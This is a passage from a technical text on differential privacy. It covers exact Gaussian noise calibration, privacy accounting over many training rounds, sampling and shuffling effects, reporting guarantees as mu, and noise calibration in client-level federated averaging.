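The general result uses the ratio of the sensitivity to the noise's standard deviation, $\mu = \Delta/\sigma$. Engineers call its reciprocal, $\sigma/\Delta$, the noise multiplier. When two neighbours differ by the full sensitivity, the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu^2/2$ and standard deviation $\mu$. In the example $\mu$ is 0.5, so the mean loss is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The loss exceeds 2 when the output is above 10.5, which happens about 9 times in 100,000 releases. Gaussian noise needs a $\delta$ above 0 because a normal distribution has some probability above any limit.

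### The classical rule

For years, researchers set Gaussian noise with the formula

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} ,$$

whose proof covers $\varepsilon$ below 1. For $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the square root is 4.84, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise must be 4.84 times the sensitivity.

The proof rests on a simple condition. If the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, the procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private, because the ratio limit holds for all other outputs and the exceptions fit within $\delta$. The loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ when the noise, measured along the direction of the change, is more than $\varepsilon/\mu - \mu/2$ standard deviations above zero. Under the classical rule, with $c$ for the square root, this threshold becomes

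$$c - \frac{\varepsilon}{2c} .$$

When $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 and $c$ is 4.84, the second term is at most 0.1. The constant 1.25 accounts for this correction and for the use of a simple upper bound on the normal tail.

### The exact condition

Balle and Wang replaced the simple condition with one that is both necessary and sufficient. The definition requires $\Pr[M(x)\in S] - e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in S] \le \delta$ for every set $S$ of outputs. The left side is largest when $S$ contains exactly the outputs whose loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, so it is enough to check that one set. For Gaussian noise both probabilities come from the normal distribution, and the smallest $\delta$ that holds for a given $\varepsilon$ is

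$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first term is the probability that the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. The second subtracts $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability of the same outputs under the neighbouring dataset. Balle and Wang also prove that the right side grows with $\mu$, so neighbours that differ by less than the full sensitivity are always safer.

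For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the solution is a noise standard deviation of 3.73 times the sensitivity. The count of smokers can be used to check this. With $\sigma = 3.73$, the loss exceeds 1 when the output is above 16.4, which happens 16.2 times in 100,000 releases if the true count is 3 and 5.58 times if it is 2. Subtracting $e \times 5.58 = 15.2$ from 16.2 leaves 1 in 100,000, which equals $\delta$.

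The simple condition omits the 15.2. It treats every output with a loss above 1 as a complete failure of privacy, although nearly all of these outputs have a loss only slightly above 1 and are also possible when the count is 2. To make such outputs rarer than 1 in 100,000, the noise must rise from 3.73 to 4.38. The classical rule also uses a rough bound on the normal tail, which raises the noise to 4.84. With that much noise, the true $\delta$ at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, and the true $\varepsilon$ at the intended $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ is 0.75. The exact calibration gives the intended guarantee with 41% less noise variance than the classical rule.

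The waste grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the classical rule requires noise of 484 times the sensitivity, while the exact condition requires 244. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the classical noise grows without limit, while the exact noise for a fixed $\delta$ levels off. The simple condition cannot be used to show this leveling off, because the mean loss is always above 0, so the loss exceeds 0 more than half the time, however much noise the clinic adds.

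No formula gives $\sigma$ directly from the exact condition, but binary search finds it quickly. The function *tff.analytics.differential_privacy.analytic_gauss_stddev* in TensorFlow Federated, Google's software for federated learning, does this for any $\varepsilon$ up to 500.

### Why the classical rule fails at large epsilon

When the noise is very small, solving the classical formula for $\varepsilon$ gives a value that is far too low. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, with noise of one twentieth of the sensitivity, the formula gives 4.84 × 20, or about 97. Here $\mu$ is 20, so the privacy loss has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. An $\varepsilon$ of 97 is about five standard deviations below the mean, so the loss almost always exceeds it. The true $\delta$ at $\varepsilon = 97$ is almost 1, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. The exact $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$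 is 284.

The error comes from the correction term $\varepsilon/(2c)$, which the proof treats as small. At $\varepsilon = 97$ this term is 10, which is larger than $c$, so the threshold falls to −5.2 standard deviations. The classical $\varepsilon$ is $4.84\mu$, which grows linearly with $\mu$, while the mean loss, $\mu^2/2$, grows quadratically. For large $\mu$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the exact $\varepsilon$ is close to $\mu^2/2 + 4.2\mu$. The table shows how the classical and exact values of $\varepsilon$ diverge.

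| Noise ÷ sensitivity | $\mu$ | Mean loss | Classical $\varepsilon$ | Exact $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.84 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 97 | 284 |

The classical rule can still add enough noise when $\varepsilon$ is above 1, although its proof does not cover that range. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the rule adds enough noise up to an $\varepsilon$ of 8.43. They also listed twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that added too little noise using the classical rule or its 2006 predecessor, which has 2 in place of 1.25. The shortfall was often minor. For example, one paper used $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, for which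 the rule gives noise of 0.4845 times the sensitivity and the exact condition requires 0.4999. The true $\varepsilon$ was about 10.4.

When the noise has a standard deviation of one twentieth of the sensitivity, the difference between the classical rule's $\varepsilon$ of 97 and the true value of 284 also matters little in practice, since neither level gives anyone meaningful protection. Rounding a count released with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the nearest whole number gives the wrong count less than once in $10^{22}$ releases. The error matters more to someone choosing noise for a target $\varepsilon$, because a Gaussian release that truly has an $\varepsilon$ of 97 needs almost twice as much noise as the classical rule gives.

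### One number for a Gaussian release

Since the exact condition contains only $\mu$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a single value of $\mu$ determines every pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that the release satisfies. Dong and colleagues use it as a privacy guarantee in its own right, called $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy. It means that detecting one person's presence is at least as hard as deciding, from one draw, which of two normal distributions produced it, when both have standard deviation 1 and their centres are $\mu$ apart. The trade-off function is

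$$G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\right) .$$

The attacker's best strategy is to pick a cutoff and answer "present" when the draw is above it. For a false positive rate of 1%, the cutoff is 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the "absent" distribution. If $\mu$ is 1, the same cutoff is 1.33 standard deviations above the centre of the "present" distribution, so the attacker detects 9.2% of members.

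The same release has an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. That pair alone does not rule out an attack that detects 80% of members at the same false positive rate. The lower figure is correct because the release also satisfies all the other pairs for Gaussian noise, which together rule out such an attack. Dong and colleagues prove that no smaller $\mu$ is valid for the Gaussian mechanism, since neighbouring datasets whose query values differ by the full sensitivity reach the trade-off function exactly.

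They consider a $\mu$ of 0.5 reasonably private and 1 borderline. They call a release with a $\mu$ of 3 basically non-private, since an attacker can keep both error rates at 7%. At 6, both can be as low as 0.1%. The labels are judgements, but the error rates follow from the formula, and an organisation can decide for itself which error rates it will accept.

A single number, $\mu$, also makes releases easier to compare. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that values of $\varepsilon$ at different $\delta$ are not comparable. A Gaussian release with $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ is more private than one with $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The exact condition gives $\mu = 1.26$ for the first and $\mu = 1.31$ for the second, so the first is harder to attack at every false positive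 rate. Releases often differ in $\delta$ because engineers usually set it according to dataset size.

Other procedures may not fit any $\mu$ well. Randomised response has only two possible answers and a trade-off function made of straight lines. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, Kulynych gives it as an example that Gaussian differential privacy cannot represent precisely. A value of $\mu$ for such a procedure can still be a valid limit, but it will overstate what an attacker can do at some error rates.

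## The privacy budget over many rounds

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.73 times the sensitivity gives a single release an $\varepsilon$ of 1 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A training run makes hundreds or thousands of releases from the same data, and an attacker can combine them. Suppose the clinic publishes its count of smokers 125 times, each time with fresh noise of standard deviation 3.73. The average of the 125 figures has a standard deviation of $3.73/\sqrt{125}$, or 0.33. Anyone who rounds that average to a whole number gets the true count 87% of the time.

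The privacy losses of the releases add up. The probability density of a series of outputs $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is the product of the density of each output given the earlier ones, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p'(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})} ,$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the densities under two neighbouring datasets. The sum also holds when a later release depends on earlier outputs, as it does in training, where each round starts from the model that the last round produced. In 2006 Dwork and colleagues already treated privacy as a budget that queries spend. The privacy budget is the total $\varepsilon$, at a fixed $\delta$, that all releases from the same data may use. A composition theorem gives an upper limit on how much of it a series of releases has used.

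The theorems published since then differ greatly in how much noise they require for the same guarantee. The next few pages use the example of a federated run of 125 rounds in which every client takes part in every round. Each round releases the sum of the clients' clipped updates plus Gaussian noise, and the whole run must have a client-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The goal is to find the smallest noise multiplier that meets this guarantee. The noise multiplier is the noise's standard deviation divided by the maximum length of one client's clipped update.

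### Basic composition

Under the simplest composition theorem, the parameters add, so if each round $t$ is $(\varepsilon_t, \delta_t)$-differentially private, the whole run is $(\sum\varepsilon_t, \sum\delta_t)$-differentially private. Splitting a total budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ equally over 125 rounds gives each round an $\varepsilon_t$ of 0.008 and a $\delta_t$ of $8\times10^{-8}$. The classical rule for a single release then requires a noise multiplier of $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta_t)}/\varepsilon_t = 5.76/0.008 \approx 719$.

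Some of this noise comes from the classical rule, not composition. With the exact condition for a single Gaussian release, the same $\varepsilon_t$ and $\delta_t$ require a multiplier of about 452. The rest comes from assuming that every round's privacy loss reaches its maximum in the attacker's favour. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), which trains an image model across institutions that all take part in every round, rejects this method as prohibitively loose for runs of tens of rounds.

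### Advanced composition

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a better bound in 2010. The loss in each round is random and often negative, meaning that the output happened to point away from the true dataset. Over many rounds, gains and losses partly cancel, and the total behaves like a random walk with a slight upward drift. For $k$ releases, each $(\varepsilon_0,\delta_0)$-differentially private, the total is

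$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon_0(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1) ,$$

with a total $\delta$ of $k\delta_0 + \delta'$. The square-root term covers the random variation, and the other term covers the drift.

Splitting $\delta$ evenly between $k\delta_0$ and $\delta'$ allows an $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.0174 per round, more than twice the 0.008 of basic composition. If the privacy loss reached its maximum in all 125 rounds, the total would be 2.2, but the standard deviation of the sum is at most about 0.19. The classical rule turns $\varepsilon_0 = 0.0174$ and $\delta_0 = 4\times10^{-8}$ into a noise multiplier of 337. Some papers, including *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), state the theorem with a looser drift term of $2k\varepsilon_0^2$, which gives a multiplier of 349.

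The bound is still far from tight because it must hold for every procedure with the given $\varepsilon_0$ and $\delta_0$, including randomised response, whose loss is always either $+\varepsilon_0$ or $-\varepsilon_0$. With a multiplier of 337, the loss of one Gaussian round has a standard deviation of 0.003, about a sixth of $\varepsilon_0$. Using the exact single-release condition reduces the multiplier to about 227, but describing each round by only $\varepsilon_0$ and $\delta_0$ still discards the true spread of its loss.

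### The moments accountant and Rényi accounting

Martín Abadi and colleagues avoided that reduction in 2016, in the paper that introduced differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard method for private training. Their moments accountant follows the average of $e^{(\alpha-1)L}$, where $L$ is the privacy loss and $\alpha$ is a number above 1. A privacy accountant is an algorithm that computes the total privacy loss of a training run. In 2017 Ilya Mironov restated the idea with the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

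$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{(\alpha-1)L}\right] .$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the limits on $D_\alpha$ for the separate rounds simply add. For one Gaussian round with noise multiplier $z$, $D_\alpha$ is $\alpha/(2z^2)$, and for $T$ rounds it is $T\alpha/(2z^2)$. Only at the end does the accountant convert the total into $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Since $e^{(\alpha-1)L}$ has a known average, it can rarely be very large, and this gives

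$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha>1}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1} + \frac{\alpha T}{2z^2}\right) .$$

*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a federated system for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, uses this formula for rounds with full participation. For its 125 rounds, the best $\alpha$ is 24.5 and the noise multiplier is 54.8, a sixth of what advanced composition requires.

The minimum can also be written as $T/(2z^2) + \sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}/z$. The first term grows in proportion to $T$ and the second only to its square root, as *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes for a bound of the same form. With $z = 54.8$ and $T = 125$ rounds, the terms are 0.02 and 0.98. With a hundred times as many rounds, they are 2.1 and 9.8, so $\varepsilon$ rises about twelvefold.

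The conversion to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ treats every loss above $\varepsilon$ as a complete failure, the same waste as in the classical rule for a single release. A sharper conversion, which researchers published in 2020, counts only the amount by which the limit is exceeded:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha>1}\left(\frac{T\alpha}{2z^2} + \ln\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)-\ln\alpha}{\alpha-1}\right) .$$

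With this formula the noise multiplier for the example falls to 45.2, at an $\alpha$ of about 17.8.

### Gaussian differential privacy

For plain Gaussian noise, the total can be computed exactly. If the 125 queries were fixed in advance, their outputs would form one list of numbers, each with Gaussian noise. One client can change each round's sum by a length of at most 1, in units of the clipping bound, so it can change the whole list by at most $\sqrt{125} = 11.18$. The list is a single Gaussian release, so it needs noise of 3.73 × 11.18 = 41.7.

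Dong, Roth and Su proved that the result also holds when each query depends on earlier outputs. In their terms, rounds with parameters $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_T$ have a total of

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_T^2} .$$

In the example, each round has a $\mu$ of 1/41.7, or 0.024, and the total is 0.268. The rule makes it easy to divide a budget among different tasks. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) gives $\mu/\sqrt{2}$ each to a stage of federated averaging and a final correction step, so the squares add up to $\mu^2$.

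The table gives the multiplier that each method requires for $\varepsilon = 1$ and the $\varepsilon$ that each method yields for the same run with a multiplier of 41.7.

| Method | Multiplier required | $\varepsilon$ reported at 41.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition, classical rule | 719 | 17.2 |
| Advanced composition, classical rule | 337 | 10.4 |
| Rényi, simple conversion | 54.8 | 1.32 |
| Rényi, sharper conversion | 45.2 | 1.09 |
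| Gaussian differential privacy | 41.7 | 1.00 |

All five values in the last column are valid upper limits for the same model, so reporting 17.2 does not make the model easier to attack. But an engineer who used basic composition to set the noise would add 17 times as much as necessary.

### Numerical accountants

The square-root rule for $\mu$ covers plain Gaussian noise. Most training runs use a random part of the data in each step, and then the output follows a mixture of Gaussian distributions, whose losses do not add up so neatly. Numerical accountants handle such cases by computing the distribution of the total loss directly. The accountant puts the loss of one round on a fine grid of values, with a probability for each. To get the distribution for two rounds, it combines every value from one round with every value from the other, an operation called convolution, which the fast Fourier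 transform does quickly. Repeated doubling then gives the distribution for long runs. From the final distribution the accountant reads off

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-e^{\varepsilon-L}\right)\right] ,$$

which gives almost no weight to a loss just above $\varepsilon$ and nearly full weight to a loss far above it.

*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) traces the method to work by Sebastian Meiser and Esfandiar Mohammadi in 2018 and to the Fourier-based accountants of Antti Koskela and colleagues. In 2021 Sivakanth Gopi, Yin Tat Lee and Lukas Wutschitz showed how the running time depends on the accuracy required. Accountants can round each value so that the reported $\varepsilon$ remains a valid upper bound. For the 125 full-participation rounds, a numerical accountant also gives 41.7, apart from rounding.

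All of these methods assume that the attacker sees the output of every round. Some analyses instead assume that only the final model is released, and can show that the privacy loss stops growing after enough rounds. According to *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026), these analyses rely on restrictive assumptions such as a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) proves a privacy bound that levels off for a noisy form of federated averaging with smooth, non-convex loss functions.

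### Amplification by random sampling

If a training step uses each record with a small probability $q$, most steps reveal nothing about any particular record. Suppose the step would have an $\varepsilon$ of $\varepsilon_0$ if it always used the record. With the record in the dataset, the output follows its distribution without the record with probability $1-q$, and the distribution with it otherwise. The probability of any set of outputs therefore exceeds its probability without the record by a factor of at most $1-q+qe^{\varepsilon_0}$, and the step's $\varepsilon$ becomes

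$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(1+q(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\right) .$$

For $q = 0.01$, sampling reduces an $\varepsilon_0$ of 1 to 0.017, an $\varepsilon_0$ of 5 to 0.91, and an $\varepsilon_0$ of 10 to 5.4. Sampling therefore helps most when each step is already fairly private.

The reduction depends on the attacker not knowing which steps used the record. In federated learning, the server often chooses the clients and knows who they are. For this reason, *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) claims no reduction for client sampling.

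When each of $T$ training steps samples records with probability $q$ and adds Gaussian noise with multiplier $\sigma$, the combined guarantee over many steps approaches Gaussian differential privacy with $\mu \approx q\sqrt{T(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$. One image classifier studied by Gomez and colleagues used 2,000 steps, a multiplier of 9.4, and a sampling probability of about 0.33. Without sampling, $\mu$ would be $\sqrt{2000}/9.4$, or 4.8. With sampling, the approximation gives 1.56, and a numerical accountant gives a safe value of 1.57. The approximation can understate the privacy loss, so it is useful for planning but not for certifying a guarantee.

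Numerical accountants improve on Rényi accounting most when training uses sampling and little noise. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) consider 10,000 steps, each including any given record with probability 1/10,000. With a noise multiplier of 0.5 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, Rényi accounting gives an $\varepsilon$ of 3.43 and a numerical accountant gives 1.96.

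A numerical accountant is exact only for the pair of distributions it starts from, and that pair may overstate the training algorithm's privacy loss. Bok studied fixed-size batches where neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. In this setting, a numerical accountant must combine two different worst cases into one pair that covers every value of $\varepsilon$, while a Rényi accountant can use a separate worst case for each $\alpha$. An improved Rényi bound gave a smaller $\varepsilon$ in many of Bok's settings, but not all.

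### Shuffled data reported as random samples

The sampling formulas assume that each record joins each batch independently with probability $q$ (Poisson sampling). Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and goes through it in batches of equal size, so every record appears exactly once per pass (an epoch). It does this because equal batches suit the hardware and random access to a very large dataset is slow. Abadi and colleagues described this difference in 2016 and said they assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. Later projects often kept the assumption while continuing to shuffle.

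Chua and colleagues measured the error for a single epoch of 10,000 steps at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. Shuffling is hardly better than using the records in a fixed, publicly known order, for which $\varepsilon$ is 10.997. With a multiplier of 1.3, $\varepsilon$ is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

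Shuffling can fail to hide which step used a record, because the other records can reveal it. Chua and colleagues compare neighbouring datasets in which one record, the target, either keeps its gradient or has it replaced by zero. Suppose each batch has 100 records, the target's clipped gradient is +1, and every other record's is −1. A batch without the target sums to −100. The batch with the target sums to −98, or to −99 if the target's gradient is zeroed. The target's batch therefore stands out in both datasets, and an attacker who finds it can examine that step alone, as if there had been no shuffling. With Poisson sampling, a dataset without the target has no such unusual batch, so the attacker remains unsure whether any step used the target.

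The error can go in either direction, since shuffling has the smaller $\delta$ for sufficiently large $\varepsilon$. But the settings above show that an $\varepsilon$ computed for Poisson sampling is not a valid limit for shuffled code. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, also found substantial gaps over several epochs, and built a system that uses massively parallel computation to do true Poisson sampling on very large datasets. An engineer who cannot do this may still report a safe $\varepsilon$ by claiming no benefit from shuffling and counting each record as one Gaussian release per epoch.

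### Random allocation

Random allocation is a compromise between shuffling and Poisson sampling. In each epoch, every record is assigned at random to one of the $M$ steps, independently of the other records. As in shuffling, each record appears exactly once per epoch, but batch sizes vary, so a smaller batch doesn't reveal that a record is missing. In a more general version, each record is assigned to exactly $k$ of $t$ steps.

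Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, give a formula that bounds the accuracy of any membership inference attack when the record is equally likely to be present or absent:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac12 + \frac14\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{M}\right)^{E}-1} ,$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The division by $M$ comes from the attacker's ignorance of the step, and the power $E$ comes from the independent assignment in each epoch. For 100 steps per epoch, 10 epochs and a multiplier of 1, the limit is 60.8%. If the attacker knew which step used the record in every epoch, $\mu$ would be $\sqrt{10}$ and an attack could be right 94% of the time. The formula is somewhat pessimistic. In their main experiments, an exact calculation for the worst case required 13% to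 20% less noise for the same limit on the attacker's accuracy.

Random allocation, which uses every record the same number of times, can provide more privacy than Poisson sampling. Under Poisson sampling, a record that has a 1% chance of joining each of 1,000 steps is used ten times on average, but about three records in a thousand are used at least twenty times. When the noise is low, the privacy loss depends mainly on the number of uses, so the most-used records determine the worst case. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, proved that random allocation is optimal in the limits of very low and very high noise among schemes that treat records independently and use them equally often on average. In tests on more than 60 training configurations, random allocation needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling. The advantage appeared at low noise, and the two schemes performed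 alike at high noise.

The accounting for random allocation is harder because the unknown step turns one epoch's output ratio into an average of $M$ ratios. An accountant must add the ratios before taking a logarithm, while ordinary composition adds the logarithms. The ratios range over many orders of magnitude, so a single evenly spaced grid would need far too many points. Feldman and Shenfeld use a grid whose spacing doubles whenever the ratio doubles, and apply the Fourier transform separately at each scale. For one training method that saves communication, their earlier accountant typically took more than an hour to reach high accuracy. The new one does the allocation step in 0.012 seconds and lowers the reported $\varepsilon$ from 0.985 to 0.92 for the same noise. With these analyses, training software that can assign records at random can combine convenient data handling with a valid,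 nearly exact guarantee.

### Setting and spending a budget

No theorem determines how large the budget should be. The US Census Bureau chose a budget for its own tables and published how it divided the total among them. Gomez and colleagues assume that regulators or similar bodies will set the allowable budget for machine learning. In a federation, the organiser may set one budget for every client, but van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, describe letting each client choose its own clipping bound, batch size and noise. *PAC-DP* (2026) tracks each client's privacy loss separately, based on the rounds it joined. With the noise multiplier of 41.7 from the example, a client whose records are used in 40 of the 125 rounds has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.54, compared with 1 for a client that joins every round.

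Engineers usually try several learning rates, clipping bounds and batch sizes on the same data and keep the settings that work best. If they run the 125 rounds ten times, the total $\mu$ is $\sqrt{10}\times 0.268$, or 0.85, and $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to about 3.6. All ten runs count even if only the best model is published, because the results of the other nine influenced the choice. To keep all ten runs within an $\varepsilon$ of 1, they would need to raise the noise multiplier from 41.7 to 132. Van Dijk and Nguyen suggest taking the settings from a similar task instead, and they warn that a search on client data needs its own privacy analysis. They also point out that normalising the data (subtracting the mean and rescaling) makes each record depend on all the others.

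Privacy accounting can also miss smaller releases. The system in *PVBRF-ID* accepts or rejects each client's update after checking its content, and the number of accepted updates affects the result. The paper states that these decisions depend on the data and are not covered by its $\varepsilon$. That figure therefore covers the noisy sums but not everything the run reveals.

The mathematics allows training to continue after the budget is used up. In the example, a 126th round would raise $\varepsilon$ only from 1 to about 1.004. But the organisation has promised a limit, so the engineers must stop training on that data. They can still use the finished model as much as they like, because predictions are post-processing, and they can train on records from people whose data they have not used before. A small budget most easily becomes a large one through retraining. A company that fits a new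 model to the same records every month with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 will have used a total $\varepsilon$ of about 4 after a year.

Engineers may also want to change the noise during training, for instance by adding less when the model is improving slowly. The standard theorems assume that the noise level of each round is fixed in advance. A privacy filter is a stopping rule that keeps the guarantee valid without this assumption. For Gaussian noise, the filter adds up the squared $\mu$ of every round and stops training before the sum exceeds the square of the budget.

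### Reporting mu in place of epsilon and delta

Machine-learning papers usually report one value of $\varepsilon$ at one value of $\delta$. Gomez and colleagues argue that they should report $\mu$ instead. They want a privacy measure that is short, ranks any two procedures correctly, and describes the usual training methods accurately. A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is short but does not meet the other two criteria. A full trade-off function is accurate, but it is long and cannot rank two procedures whose curves cross.

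They propose taking the trade-off function from a numerical accountant and finding the smallest $\mu$ whose Gaussian curve never overstates the privacy shown by the true curve. This $\mu$ is a valid bound at the actual number of steps, unlike the approximation for sampled noise. They also calculate the distance between the two curves, which they call the regret. If the regret is below 0.01, $\mu$ overstates the largest gap between an attack's true and false positive rates by at most two percentage points. They found that the regret was this low for private training with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps.

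For the image classifier, a $\mu$ of 1.57 means an attack that wrongly flags 10% of non-members can detect at most 61% of members. Its developers had reported an $\varepsilon$ of 8 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and that pair alone would limit detection to 99.95%, which is practically no limit. The regret is about 0.001 for $\mu$, compared with 0.217 for the single pair.

A single $\mu$ does not summarize every procedure well. Any procedure with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0 satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with a $\mu$ of 1.23, but this $\mu$ would allow an attack that detects 14% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The true limit on detection at that error rate is 2.7%. If only one $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair with a $\delta$ above 0 is known for a procedure, there may be no finite $\mu$, because the procedure could publish the entire database with probability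 $\delta$. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the full curve or the tightest guarantee available.

Even where the fit is excellent, $\mu$ describes only the computation that the accountant analysed. Gomez and colleagues tested the fit for Poisson sampling and add/remove neighbours, so a $\mu$ computed this way for code that shuffles the data is as wrong as the corresponding $\varepsilon$. Readers also can't tell from $\mu$ alone whether the engineers counted their tuning runs or what the privacy unit is. For example, a record-level $\mu$ of 0.268 can mean a $\mu$ of up to 3.2 for a patient with twelve records.

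## Noise calibration in federated averaging

A noise multiplier sets the amount of noise relative to the sensitivity, so an engineer must limit how much one client can change the sum before calculating the actual amount. The noise harms the model less when more clients contribute to the sum. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) worked out this calibration for federated averaging in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, and many later systems use variants of their algorithm.

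### The client-level algorithm

Before training, the engineer fixes the probability $q$ of choosing a client, a maximum update length $S$ and a noise multiplier $z$. With $K$ clients in total, each round has five steps:

1. The server picks each client independently with probability $q$, so it gets $qK$ clients on average.
2. Each chosen client trains the current model on its own data and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The difference, $\Delta_k$, is its update.
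3. The client clips its update. If the Euclidean length of the whole list of numbers exceeds $S$, the client scales the list down to length $S$.
4. The server sums the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every number in the sum.
5. The server divides the result by $qK$ and adds it to the model.

In symbols, the new parameters are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{qK}\left(\sum_k \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2S^2 I)\right) .$$

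The three hospitals from the first section changed the weight for age by +0.10, −0.10 and +0.30. Suppose all three take part, count equally and train only that weight. Clipping at $S = 0.2$ shrinks the last update to +0.20 and lowers the average change from 0.10 to 0.067. With $z = 1$, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 0.2/3, or 0.067, which is as large as the average change after clipping.

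The sensitivity follows from step 3. Every client in a round starts from the same model, so adding one client leaves the other updates unchanged and adds an update of length at most $S$ to the sum. Dividing the sum by the constant $qK$ means the average changes by at most $S/(qK)$, and the noise on the average has standard deviation $zS/(qK)$. An accountant can then combine the privacy loss across rounds.

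The divisor has to be a constant that the engineer sets in advance. Suppose instead that the server divided by the number of clients that actually took part, $m$, and that their average update was $\bar\Delta$. An extra client with update $\Delta$ would change the average by

$$\frac{m\bar\Delta + \Delta}{m+1} - \bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta - \bar\Delta}{m+1} ,$$

which can be as long as $2S/(m+1)$. If only one other client took part, that is $S$. Random sampling makes such a round possible, however unlikely, and sensitivity is a maximum over all cases. An engineer who expected 1,000 clients and set the noise for a sensitivity of $S/1000$ would have added a thousand times too little for the worst case.

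The server could instead divide by the actual number of clients, or by a fixed minimum if fewer participate. McMahan and colleagues prove that the sensitivity is then at most $2S$ divided by the minimum, so this version needs at least twice as much noise as a constant divisor. In their tests, the constant divisor trained the model just as well. Its only drawback is that variation in the number of clients makes the step slightly too short or too long, typically by about 3% when 1,000 are expected.

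### The Reddit experiment

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on next-word prediction, which phone keyboards use to suggest words. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time, on Reddit posts by 763,430 users, with 1,600 words from each. The model had 1.35 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Accuracy is the share of test words for which the model's top guess is correct after 5,000 rounds, and $\delta$ is $10^{-9}$.

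| Expected users per round | $S$ | Noise on each parameter | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none | none | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

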